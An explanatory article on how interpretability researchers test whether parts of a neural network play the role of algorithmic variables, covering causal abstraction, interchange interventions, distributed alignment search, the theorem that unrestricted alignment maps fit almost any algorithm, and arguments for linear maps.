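# Naturalness and simplicity constraints on maps between network activations and high-level variables

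## What does it mean to say that part of a network plays the role of a variable?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. Many of its explanations say that some part of the network's internal activity plays the role of a variable in a simple algorithm. In a network that judges whether shapes match, for instance, one quantity among thousands of numbers might play the role of the variable "the first two shapes are equal". Such a claim requires a map from the numbers to the variable, and it is only as good as that map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the map is unrestricted. Researchers have therefore proposed that the map should be natural or simple in some sense. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and David Lewis had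 already disagreed about a closely related problem, which is what connects words to the things they mean.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and passes the result through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's *activations*. BERT-base, an early language model, has 12 layers, each with 768 activations for every word or piece of a word.

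Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that a network's weights and activations already provide a complete causal account of what it does. But this account doesn't help people understand the principles at work, so researchers look for a simpler description that is still true of the network.

A standard test case is the *hierarchical equality* task, which psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. AABB and ABCD get "yes", and ABCC gets "no". The obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two results agree. The results of the first two checks are *high-level variables*, meaning quantities in a proposed algorithm.

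Other algorithms also solve the task. For example, one could store only the first object and make every comparison at the last step. It would give the same answer on every input, so we can distinguish the two algorithms only by changing an intermediate value.

A *causal model* consists of a list of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. The three-step algorithm is a causal model with seven variables (four objects, two intermediate results and an answer). A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every unit and the weights as its rules. An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule, sets the variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Given AABC, the algorithm returns "no". If we intervene to set "the first pair is equal" to false, the answer becomes "yes", although the objects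 have not changed.

A *role claim* is the claim that part of a network's activations behaves like a particular variable in an algorithm, both in ordinary runs and under interventions. For the claim to be true, inputs must cause that part, and it must affect outputs, as the algorithm specifies.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out the three-step algorithm. A cut-down version, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1, has thirteen units in all and needs only pencil and paper. Call the inputs x₁ to x₄. The first hidden layer measures differences within each pair, in both directions:

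a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one of a₁ and a₂ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and a₃ + a₄ does the same for the last two. The second hidden layer compares these two sizes and also passes them on:

b₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄), b₂ = max(0, a₃ + a₄ − a₁ − a₂)
b₃ = a₁ + a₂, b₄ = a₃ + a₄

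The output unit is y = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 0.99b₃ − 0.99b₄). The answer is "yes" if y is zero and "no" if y is above zero.

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the right answer is "no". The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). This gives y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above zero, so the network answers "no".

Most of this research relies on the *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of a network's state on one input, the *base*, with the value it has on another input, the *source*. In this example, the base is again (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1, 1). On the source, the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). We copy a₁ and a₂ from the source run into the base run, keep a₃ and a₄ as they were, and compute the rest.

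| | Base run | Source run | Base run with a₁, a₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last max | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

The swap changes the network's answer from "no" to "yes". The "yes" can't have been carried over from the source, because both ordinary runs ended in "no". It comes from combining the source's first pair, whose members differ, with the base's second pair, whose members also differ. The same swap in the algorithm also gives "yes". On the base, "the first pair is equal" is true and "the second pair is equal" is false. Replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source, which is false, makes the two variables agree.

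The minus signs in the last layer are essential. If the weights were +0.99, the patched run would end at y = 1.98 and the answer would stay "no". The network would also get every ordinary input with two unequal pairs wrong. The parent network has the same signs. Its output formula subtracts both terms, and the code in Geiger's notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* sets the two weights to −0.999999. Weights of zero would also work on inputs of 0 and 1, but the subtraction matters when objects can differ by different amounts. On (3, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, by 3 and by 1. Without the subtraction, y would be 2 and the network would wrongly answer "no". Subtracting makes the sum 2 − 3.96, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes".

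One successful swap proves little, but this network is small enough to test every swap. With 16 inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for the first-pair variable, another 256 for the second-pair variable, and 4,096 when both variables get new values from separate sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, because the answer depends only on whether a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄ are zero. The network therefore has an *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) of 1, where IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

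### Where the map comes in

The swap above assigned a₁ and a₂ to the first pair and a₃ and a₄ to the second. If a researcher instead assigns a₁ and a₃ to the first-pair variable and a₂ and a₄ to the second-pair variable, the swap does nothing for the same base and source, since a₁ and a₃ are zero in both runs. The network still outputs "no" where the algorithm outputs "yes". Over all 256 combinations the two agree 146 times, an IIA of 0.57, when guessing would get about half. The network and the algorithm haven't changed, so the different result comes entirely from how the units are matched to the variables.

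An *alignment map* is an invertible function that re-describes activations so that a researcher can match parts of the new description to high-level variables. It must be invertible because the researcher makes the swap in the new description and then has to convert the result back into ordinary activations before the rest of the network can run. In the equality network, the alignment map leaves the activations unchanged, and the researcher only sorts units into groups. The *class of maps* is the set of alignment maps that an analysis allows.

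The second ingredient is a translation from activation values to values of the variable. In the equality network, (0, 0) in the first two units means "equal" and anything else means "different", so the translation discards which input was larger and by how much. In practice, researchers don't have to write this translation down. For each input, they assign the units' state the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that this can fail, because two inputs may put the units into the same state even though the algorithm's variable differs between them. In that case, the role claim is false for that grouping.

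With these pieces the relation itself can be stated exactly. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm and τ for the whole translation from network states to algorithm states. Then H is a *causal abstraction* of L under τ if, for every input x and every intervention i in the permitted set,

τ(L with i, run on x) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Theorists of causation developed this condition for causal models in general, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early application of it to neural networks. IIA came slightly later, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on training a network to have a chosen causal structure.

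IIA is a weaker test than the definition. It uses only states that some real input produces, so it doesn't test how the network would react to activations that never occur. It also compares only final outputs, so a network that answered "yes" to everything would score 1 against any algorithm that did the same, whatever intermediate variables the algorithm used. This second weakness matters less for a task like hierarchical equality, where the output depends on both intermediate variables.

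### Why trained networks usually need a rotation first

Someone who builds a network by hand can give each variable its own units. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error and does not enforce this separation. In a trained network, a single unit typically takes part in several roles, and each role involves many units.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty using a network with two hidden units that computes "p and q". The inputs x₁ and x₂ represent p and q as 0 or 1. The hidden layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, so that h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. If h₁ played the role of p, replacing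 its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) would make the answer "true", since q is already true. But h₁ on the source is 0.60 and h₂ on the base is 0.94, so the result is 1.54 − 1.8 = −0.26. The answer stays "false", so the single unit h₁ does not play the role of p.

The swap gives the right answer if we first turn the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, so that its two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value gives (1, 1). Turning this forward again gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the sum becomes 1.88 − 1.8 = 0.08, which counts as "true", as the algorithm requires. The variable lies along a direction that runs across both units, and the earlier negative finding came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

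In two dimensions one can find the angle by looking at the weights, but in a real layer one has to search. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, searches by gradient descent. It follows a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", which means choosing an algorithm first and then looking for a place in the network that fits it. The steps are as follows.

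1. Choose the algorithm, the layer, and how many dimensions each high-level variable may occupy. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix R, which need not be a good one at the start.
3. In the rotated base activations, overwrite the coordinates that belong to the variable with those from the source. Multiply by R⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations, and let the remaining layers run.
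4. Perform the matching interchange intervention on the algorithm, and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
5. Adjust R slightly to shrink that gap, and repeat over many combinations of base and source.

If b and s are the activations on base and source, the patched activations in step 3 are R⁻¹(P₀Rb + P₁Rs). Here P₁ keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. With several variables, each has its own source, which fills that variable's block of coordinates. The base term preserves everything the network represents that is not part of the algorithm.

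DAS changes only R during the search, so it does not train the network itself. But the target in step 4 comes from the algorithm being tested, so DAS searches for the rotation under which the hypothesis fits best. That search has a lot of freedom, because specifying a rotation in 768 dimensions takes 294,528 numbers.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it was perfect on objects it had never seen, then ran DAS with the three-step algorithm. In the first layer, with 16 units, IIA reached 1.00. Groups of whole units scored much lower. The best grouping found by brute-force search reached 0.60, and the one closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The rival algorithm that keeps a record of the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in that layer, about chance, even with a rotation. So in this small network, allowing rotations made it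 possible to find the equality variables without also making a wrong algorithm fit. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

Even a perfect score can leave open what a set of dimensions represents. The same paper applies DAS to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. In layer 9, a set of 256 rotated dimensions scored 1.00 as the variable "this word entails that word" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside those dimensions and found that the dimensions split almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.98, into separate representations of the two words, so they encoded the words' identities rather than the relation between them. The researchers ran the same test on the equality network, looking for the identity of the first object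 inside the representation of "the first pair is equal". The score stayed at about 0.5, so that network does seem to represent the relation itself.

Researchers using DAS at first had to find the number of dimensions per variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. The restriction to rotations is partly for convenience. Geiger, Wu and colleagues note that any invertible and differentiable function would work in principle, but would be harder to implement efficiently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) replaces R with a general learnable, invertible function and reserves a block of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the preprint of the paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, argues against building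 any limit on these functions into the theory. Rotations should be enough if networks encode concepts as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis), but a framework that assumed this might rule out real structure.

Most analyses still restrict the class of maps in one or more of four ways. An *axis-aligned* map can sort whole units into groups, as in the equality network, but cannot mix their activations. A *linear* map can also form weighted sums of activations, and the rotations in DAS are the usual example. A *sparse* map ties each high-level variable to only a few elements. These can be units, or features from a large learned dictionary in which few features are active on any one input. A map that is *short to describe* takes few bits to write down in some fixed coding language.

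## Why does allowing every map make role claims empty?

The definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, so each of these four restrictions is an addition to it. Philosophers saw the need for some restriction long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. If he was right, a rock runs every program, and we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it computes something.

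Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes how to map a rock's physical states onto an automaton's states. His example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Chalmers labels the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. He then defines a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock therefore goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any automaton that takes no inputs. In a similar argument from 1992, as Shagrir recounts it, the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word-processing program.

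Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the automaton, whereas an implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. If something had knocked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't cover. And if the automaton also has states C and D that this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that leads from C to D. Chalmers chose not to rely on the simpler objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state of a rock, because he doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support that objection.

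But Chalmers himself showed that this demand is easy to meet. Any system with a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton without inputs. For example, an automaton might alternate between A and B if it starts in one of them, and between C and D if it starts in one of those. We can map odd clock readings to A and even ones to B when the dial is at 1, and odd readings to C and even ones to D when it is at 2. All the counterfactuals then hold, because whichever state the system is in, it would go on to the right next state.

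Chalmers's solution was to require component structure as well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the relevant automata as having states made up of several values. The physical system must have a suitable part for each value, and the causal relations among the parts must match the automaton's rules.

A neural network's weights determine what it would do under any intervention, its parts are clearly separate, and interchange interventions directly test the counterfactuals about those parts. These properties seem to make it an ideal case for this standard, but an alignment map can create a problem by replacing the network's own parts with new ones.

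### A circuit that gains a variable by relabelling

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two small circuits for hierarchical equality. Write same(p, q) for the function that gives 1 if p and q are equal and 0 otherwise, which engineers call XNOR. The ordinary circuit follows the three-step algorithm:

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂), B₂ = same(A₃, A₄), C = same(B₁, B₂)

The other circuit has different intermediate variables:

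D₁ = same(A₁, A₂), D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄)), C = D₂

Here D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. No variable in this circuit holds the result "the second pair matches". D₁ holds the result for the first pair, but it has no effect on anything.

Now relabel the intermediate state. Keep D₁ under the name B₁, and replace D₂ with same(D₁, D₂) under the name B₂.

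| First pair matches | Second pair matches | D₁ | D₂ | same(D₁, D₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the relabelled circuit has a variable for the second pair. The relabelling is also invertible, since D₁ is B₁ and D₂ is same(B₁, B₂). It therefore qualifies as an alignment map.

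It also passes the interchange test. With the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (0, 1, 1, 1) from the hand-built network example, copying the source's value for "the first pair matches" should change the answer from 0 to 1.

| | Base | Source | Base with D₁ from the source | Base with relabelled B₁ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁, D₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B₁, B₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
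| Answer C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copying D₁ alone does nothing, as expected of a variable with no effects. Copying B₁ in the new description gives the right answer, because converting back to the circuit's own variables changes D₂ from 0 to 1. It also gives the right answer for every other choice of base and source. The conversion computes D₂ as same(B₁, B₂), which is the last step of the algorithm, so the map carries out a step that the circuit is supposed to carry out.

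The interventions involved are odd in another way. To hold "the first pair matches" at 0 for every input, it isn't enough to fix some variables at chosen values. We have to set D₁ to 0 and also give D₂ a new rule, under which it is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. To hold the variable at 1, we set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ equal to same(A₃, A₄). (Geiger and colleagues announce the intervention for 0 but list the replacements for 1.)

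A linear map could not do this relabelling. The four states of D₁ and D₂ form the corners of a square, and the relabelling swaps the two corners where D₁ is 0 and leaves the other two in place. A linear map cannot flip one side of a square without flipping the opposite side. Geiger and colleagues accept that some people may feel strongly that the second circuit does not carry out the three-step algorithm, but they are willing to count it as an implementation in a minimal sense.

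### The theorem and its five assumptions

Such relabellings also exist for circuits that were not designed to have them. Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for any network and any algorithm that meet the five assumptions listed below, there is an alignment map, made up of one invertible function per layer, under which the network and the algorithm agree on all interchange interventions. These include interventions that copy several variables from different sources, and ones whose source run was itself patched.

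1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify. Networks that accept arbitrary real numbers do not, and this excludes the equality network in the paper's own experiments, whose inputs are real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer. This excludes networks that discard information, such as the hand-built equality network, where the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave the first two units at zero. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfy the assumption before training, if we treat their random weights as exact real numbers.
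3. In every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one setting of the activations. This excludes networks with answers that they can never give. Language models with large vocabularies could have this defect in principle, but it appears to be rare in practice.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable must be able to have a unit of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one unit to spare in every layer. This excludes networks that are too shallow or too narrow.
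5. The network gives the correct answer on every input, which excludes any network that makes mistakes.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the task. The network also has to solve it, so the two give the same output for every input. The theorem concerns how a network gets from inputs to these known outputs. It does not imply that a network that sorts film reviews can also add numbers.

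This still leaves a huge range of algorithms, many of them absurd. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions correctly, with 1 for "yes". One possible algorithm has two variables. The first, g, is whether the question has an even number of letters, and the second is same(g, correct answer). The algorithm outputs 1 if the two variables are equal. It always answers correctly, because same(g, same(g, answer)) equals the answer. Both variables affect the output. If the network meets the assumptions, there is a map under which it answers questions by counting letters. We could replace g with any other yes-or-no fact about the input, so a role claim that allows every map doesn't narrow down what the network does.

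### How the proof builds the map

The proof works through the network layer by layer. To see the main idea, suppose a network solves hierarchical equality for inputs of 0 and 1 and, unlike the hand-built one, gives each of the 16 inputs different activations. We can number the inputs by reading them as binary, so that (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7. We can then describe the state of a chosen layer with three coordinates, one for each equality variable and one spare.

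For ordinary runs, the map can write the input's number into every coordinate, so the base becomes (13, 13, 13) and the source (7, 7, 7). A look-up table then translates the first and second coordinates into values for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", respectively. Because each coordinate identifies the whole input, the table can contain any variable we like.

An interchange intervention on the first variable gives (7, 13, 13). No ordinary run produces this description, so we can choose which activations it stands for. According to the table, the first pair of input 7 and the second pair of input 13 are each unequal, so the algorithm would answer "yes". We therefore pick activations from which the rest of the network answers "yes", and let the map convert (7, 13, 13) into those. We do the same for every other mixture, matching the algorithm's answer each time.

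For the map to be invertible, each mixture needs activations that nothing else uses. The third assumption provides at least one setting of the layer that clearly leads to each answer. Small changes to that setting don't change the answer, so there are uncountably many suitable settings. The first assumption ensures that there are only countably many ordinary states and mixtures, so there are always enough settings. In the general proof, the coordinates are real numbers chosen so that two different states differ in every coordinate. The spare coordinate records the earlier variables, which later layers need. Finally, the proof extends the map to all remaining activations while keeping it invertible.

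In a patched run, the network only has to keep its inputs apart and be able to produce each answer. The look-up table and the choice of activations supply everything else, including what the algorithm would have answered. The map is contrived because it fits the claim one case at a time. The researchers call it "a form of extreme overfitting" and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that a learned one would work on new inputs.

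### Maps that can be learned from data

They therefore tested whether training finds similar maps in practice, using three classes of map. The first could only sort whole units into groups. The second consisted of rotations (with reflections), as in DAS. The third consisted of RevNets, neural networks with layers that one can undo exactly, so that the whole map is invertible. A RevNet with more layers or wider ones can fit more complicated functions. For each class, they measured IIA on interventions not used to train the map.

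The first test used a network for hierarchical equality with three hidden layers of 16 units each. Each object was a list of four real numbers, and the network was right more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, both for the three-step algorithm and for one that stores only whether the first pair matches. This drop would suggest that the network computes these variables early and has merged them by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, however, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the variables are.

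An experiment on a related task is more informative, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks "the first and middle pairs both match" and "the middle and last pairs both match", and answers "yes" if either is true. Another checks "the middle pair matches" and "the first or last pair matches", and answers "yes" if both are true. The researchers trained one network to represent the first algorithm's variables in fixed units of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second algorithm's variables.

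With rotations in the second layer, each network scored about 1 for the algorithm it had learned. For the other algorithm, the first network scored around 0.75 and the second around 0.65. With RevNets, both algorithms scored at or near 1 in both networks. A researcher who allowed RevNets could not have told which algorithm each network had learned, although the networks differed by construction and the difference was visible with the simpler maps.

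The researchers then tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of language models released for research. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben were at the station, and Ben handed a ticket to" and should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. The score compares only the two names, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers trained each map with a million interventions in the middle layer and gave the variable half of that layer's dimensions.

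Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet the researchers aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, though less accurately with the fully trained 31M and 70M models. They even reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Shallower maps could also score well later in training. The 410M model's accuracy on the task began to rise around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every step, including before training. A four-layer one did the same except for a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been ignoring context and predicting common words. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The small equality network showed a similar pattern. The most complex maps scored over 80% in its first layer before training, and simpler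 maps caught up as training went on.

These maps were sometimes hard to find. While the researchers were training a map for the untrained 31M model, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. They also tried five other training runs of the 410M model. One of these models never learned the task. Another learned it, but no map aligned with it, and the researchers suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

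### What high scores on untrained networks mean

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained networks or the two small Pythia models, which do not solve it. A network that can't do the task can still agree with the algorithm 100% of the time, though this seems impossible at first.

Untrained networks can score well on IIA because it covers only patched runs. In a patched run, the inverse map receives a mixture of two descriptions, and it has been trained to return activations from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In an ordinary run, applying the map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so an untrained network still does no better than chance. The full definition of causal abstraction also requires agreement when nobody intervenes, and by that standard the algorithm is not an abstraction of these networks. The results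 on untrained networks therefore reveal a weakness in IIA when the map is flexible, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy alongside IIA, as the researchers do, would expose these cases. It would not expose the wrong matches in the experiment with three pairs, because those networks solved their task almost perfectly.

Another check is to test the map on new material. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the 410M model with test names that weren't in the training set, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, RevNets still scored 100% and rotations scored fairly high. The paper's main text presents the failure as general, but its appendix shows it only for the untrained model.

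A likely reason is that an untrained model has no common way of handling different names, so the map has to handle each name separately, much as the look-up table does in the proof. A trained model apparently treats names alike to some extent, so the map can generalise from some names to others. Testing with new names therefore catches the worst kind of contrived map without limiting the class of maps in advance. But passing the test doesn't prove that the model uses the variable. The order of the names follows from their positions in the sentence, so if the model represents those positions in the same way for all names, a flexible map could work out the order by itself, even for new names. The evidence also comes from a single task and a single model size.

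### An algorithm that no map could fit

Geiger and colleagues' description of the same experiments seems to contradict this. They write that the interventions required by the theorem "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks, but the original paper reports near-perfect scores with such networks.

The two accounts seem to be about different algorithms. The researchers also tested a third algorithm, the rival that stores only the first object, on the equality network. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three classes of map. Geiger and colleagues are right about this algorithm, but their remark is too broad for the other two.

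The theorem guarantees a map that fits the training data, but when the RevNet was trained on the full set of 1.28 million interventions, it never scored above 0.55, even on that data. Poor generalisation therefore could not fully explain the failure. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the RevNet scored over 0.99 on them. So it could memorise a small number of cases but could not represent the function needed for a large number.

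They also checked whether the network had lost the information about which object came first. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two gave the same activations, and this held for each of ten random seeds. But the network does push some inputs very close together. The researchers compared the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both equality variables with the smallest distance between inputs that don't. Before the first layer, the second distance is about twice the first, and in the third layer it is about 45 times the first. Information about which object came first survives only in tiny differences between activations, which a map has to magnify enormously to use.

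Limiting a map's capacity excludes some false role claims but not others, depending on how the network happens to arrange its activations. A RevNet of limited size did not fit the third algorithm to the network. That algorithm stores the first object and is probably not what the network does. But a RevNet of the same depth and width did fit the wrong algorithm to the networks trained on three pairs. A larger RevNet might fit the third algorithm too, since a suitable map may well exist.

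A similar problem arose earlier with *probes*, small models that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the link between activations and variable, and we then learn little from its success about what the network itself encodes. Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. They now face the same question about alignment maps, although causal abstraction had seemed to avoid it by testing what activations do and not only what one can predict from them.

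The "dilemma" in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, while one who allows every map can confirm almost any algorithm. The researchers recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. In the 410M model, scores with rotations followed the model's own accuracy more closely than scores with RevNets did. The researchers take this as a hint in favour of linear maps, but say they cannot formalise the intuition. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

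## Why are maps usually required to be linear, and what does that miss?

Researchers usually justify limiting alignment maps to linear ones, such as rotations, by citing the *linear representation hypothesis*. This hypothesis has several versions, which place different requirements on the map.

### One direction, one subspace, or perpendicular subspaces

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which a concept corresponds to a single direction φ in activation space. This direction is a list with one number per unit. Multiplying each activation in h by the matching number and adding the results gives the projection φ·h, which roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of φ to h should change the network's behaviour accordingly. The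 strong form of the hypothesis holds that all concepts work this way and that h is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while the weak form holds that only some concepts do.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses a looser version, in which information lies in linear subspaces, which can be lines, planes or flat spaces of higher dimension. DAS relies on this version because a researcher can give each variable as many rotated coordinates as necessary.

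Rotations also require the new coordinates to be at right angles to each other. Suppose two units store p and q as h₁ = p + q and h₂ = q. Both variables can be recovered linearly, since p = h₁ − h₂ and q = h₂. Take a base with p = q = 0, so h = (0, 0), and a source with p = q = 1, so h = (2, 1). Copying only p should give p = 1 and q = 0, which is h = (1, 0). A rotation that treats h₁ as the variable gives (2, 0), where p is 2. A rotation that measures p correctly, along the diagonal direction of h₁ − h₂, also has to move the state along that diagonal, which gives (0.5, −0.5), where p is 1 but q has changed to −0.5. The invertible linear map that re-describes the state as (h₁ − h₂, h₂) gives the correct result, (1, 0). So if DAS finds nothing, the variable may still be linearly encoded, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the others.

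### Why linear maps might deserve special treatment

The main argument for requiring linear maps is that the rest of the network can easily use linearly encoded information. Each layer starts by computing Wh + b, where h is the list of activations it receives, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If a variable equals w·h for some list of weights w, a single unit in the next layer can receive it directly. If the variable is encoded non-linearly, the network needs extra computation to extract it first. The same holds in transformers, where the attention and feedforward parts of each layer rescale the activations and then multiply them by weight matrices.

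This argument also applies to what an alignment map may add. Let z = Ah be a re-description of the activations, where A is an invertible matrix. Then Wh + b = (WA⁻¹)z + b, so a layer that reads h is equivalent to an ordinary layer that reads z with different weights. The map therefore does nothing that the next layer's own weights couldn't do. The relabelling of the small equality circuit was different because it included a non-linear step. However, a linear map can still add variables together, so it can find a direction for p + q in a layer that stores only p and q.

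Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb, treating information that can be decoded linearly from neurons as easy for other parts of the brain to use. They also argue that if a map relies on encodings foreign to how a network works, there is little reason to expect a claim about the role its activations play to hold for new inputs.

But the argument covers only one step of reading. A network with ten layers left can extract information that no single linear step could. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel et al., 2022) proposes a more exact standard for probes. Under this standard, a probe that measures how much information a component could extract should have the same form as that component, so that the two are equally powerful.

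For alignment maps, this principle supports linearity only in some places. It fits the last layer of a language model, where a single matrix turns activations into scores for the next word. In an earlier layer, whether it supports a linear map depends on which later part of the network we consider. A single unit computes a linear function of the activations before applying its ReLU. The whole remainder of the network can compute much more complex functions, and a map with that much power could again carry out the algorithm by itself. The principle also concerns only what a component could extract from the activations, not whether it does extract it.

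### Do hard tasks force networks into linear agreement?

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical reason to think that linear maps are enough for comparing networks. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them have to be more alike. The theory compares networks by the sums their units compute before applying ReLU or a smooth version of it. Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if one linear map, plus a constant, turns the first network's sums into the second's on every input. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

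By one theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then all the units that the task uses in the earlier layer are strongly aligned. With ReLU, a unit counts as used if its pre-activation is negative on some inputs and positive on others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. The output of such a unit bends where the pre-activation crosses zero, so the next layer's values bend there too. An invertible linear map can't remove that bend. If the second network is weakly aligned at the next layer, its values must therefore bend at the same place, so it needs a unit that crosses zero there too.

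A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned in their final layer, and every earlier layer is minimal (roughly, no unit is redundant), then they are strongly aligned in the earlier layers too. The theorem also excludes a set of exceptional weight values, which has zero volume among all possible weights.

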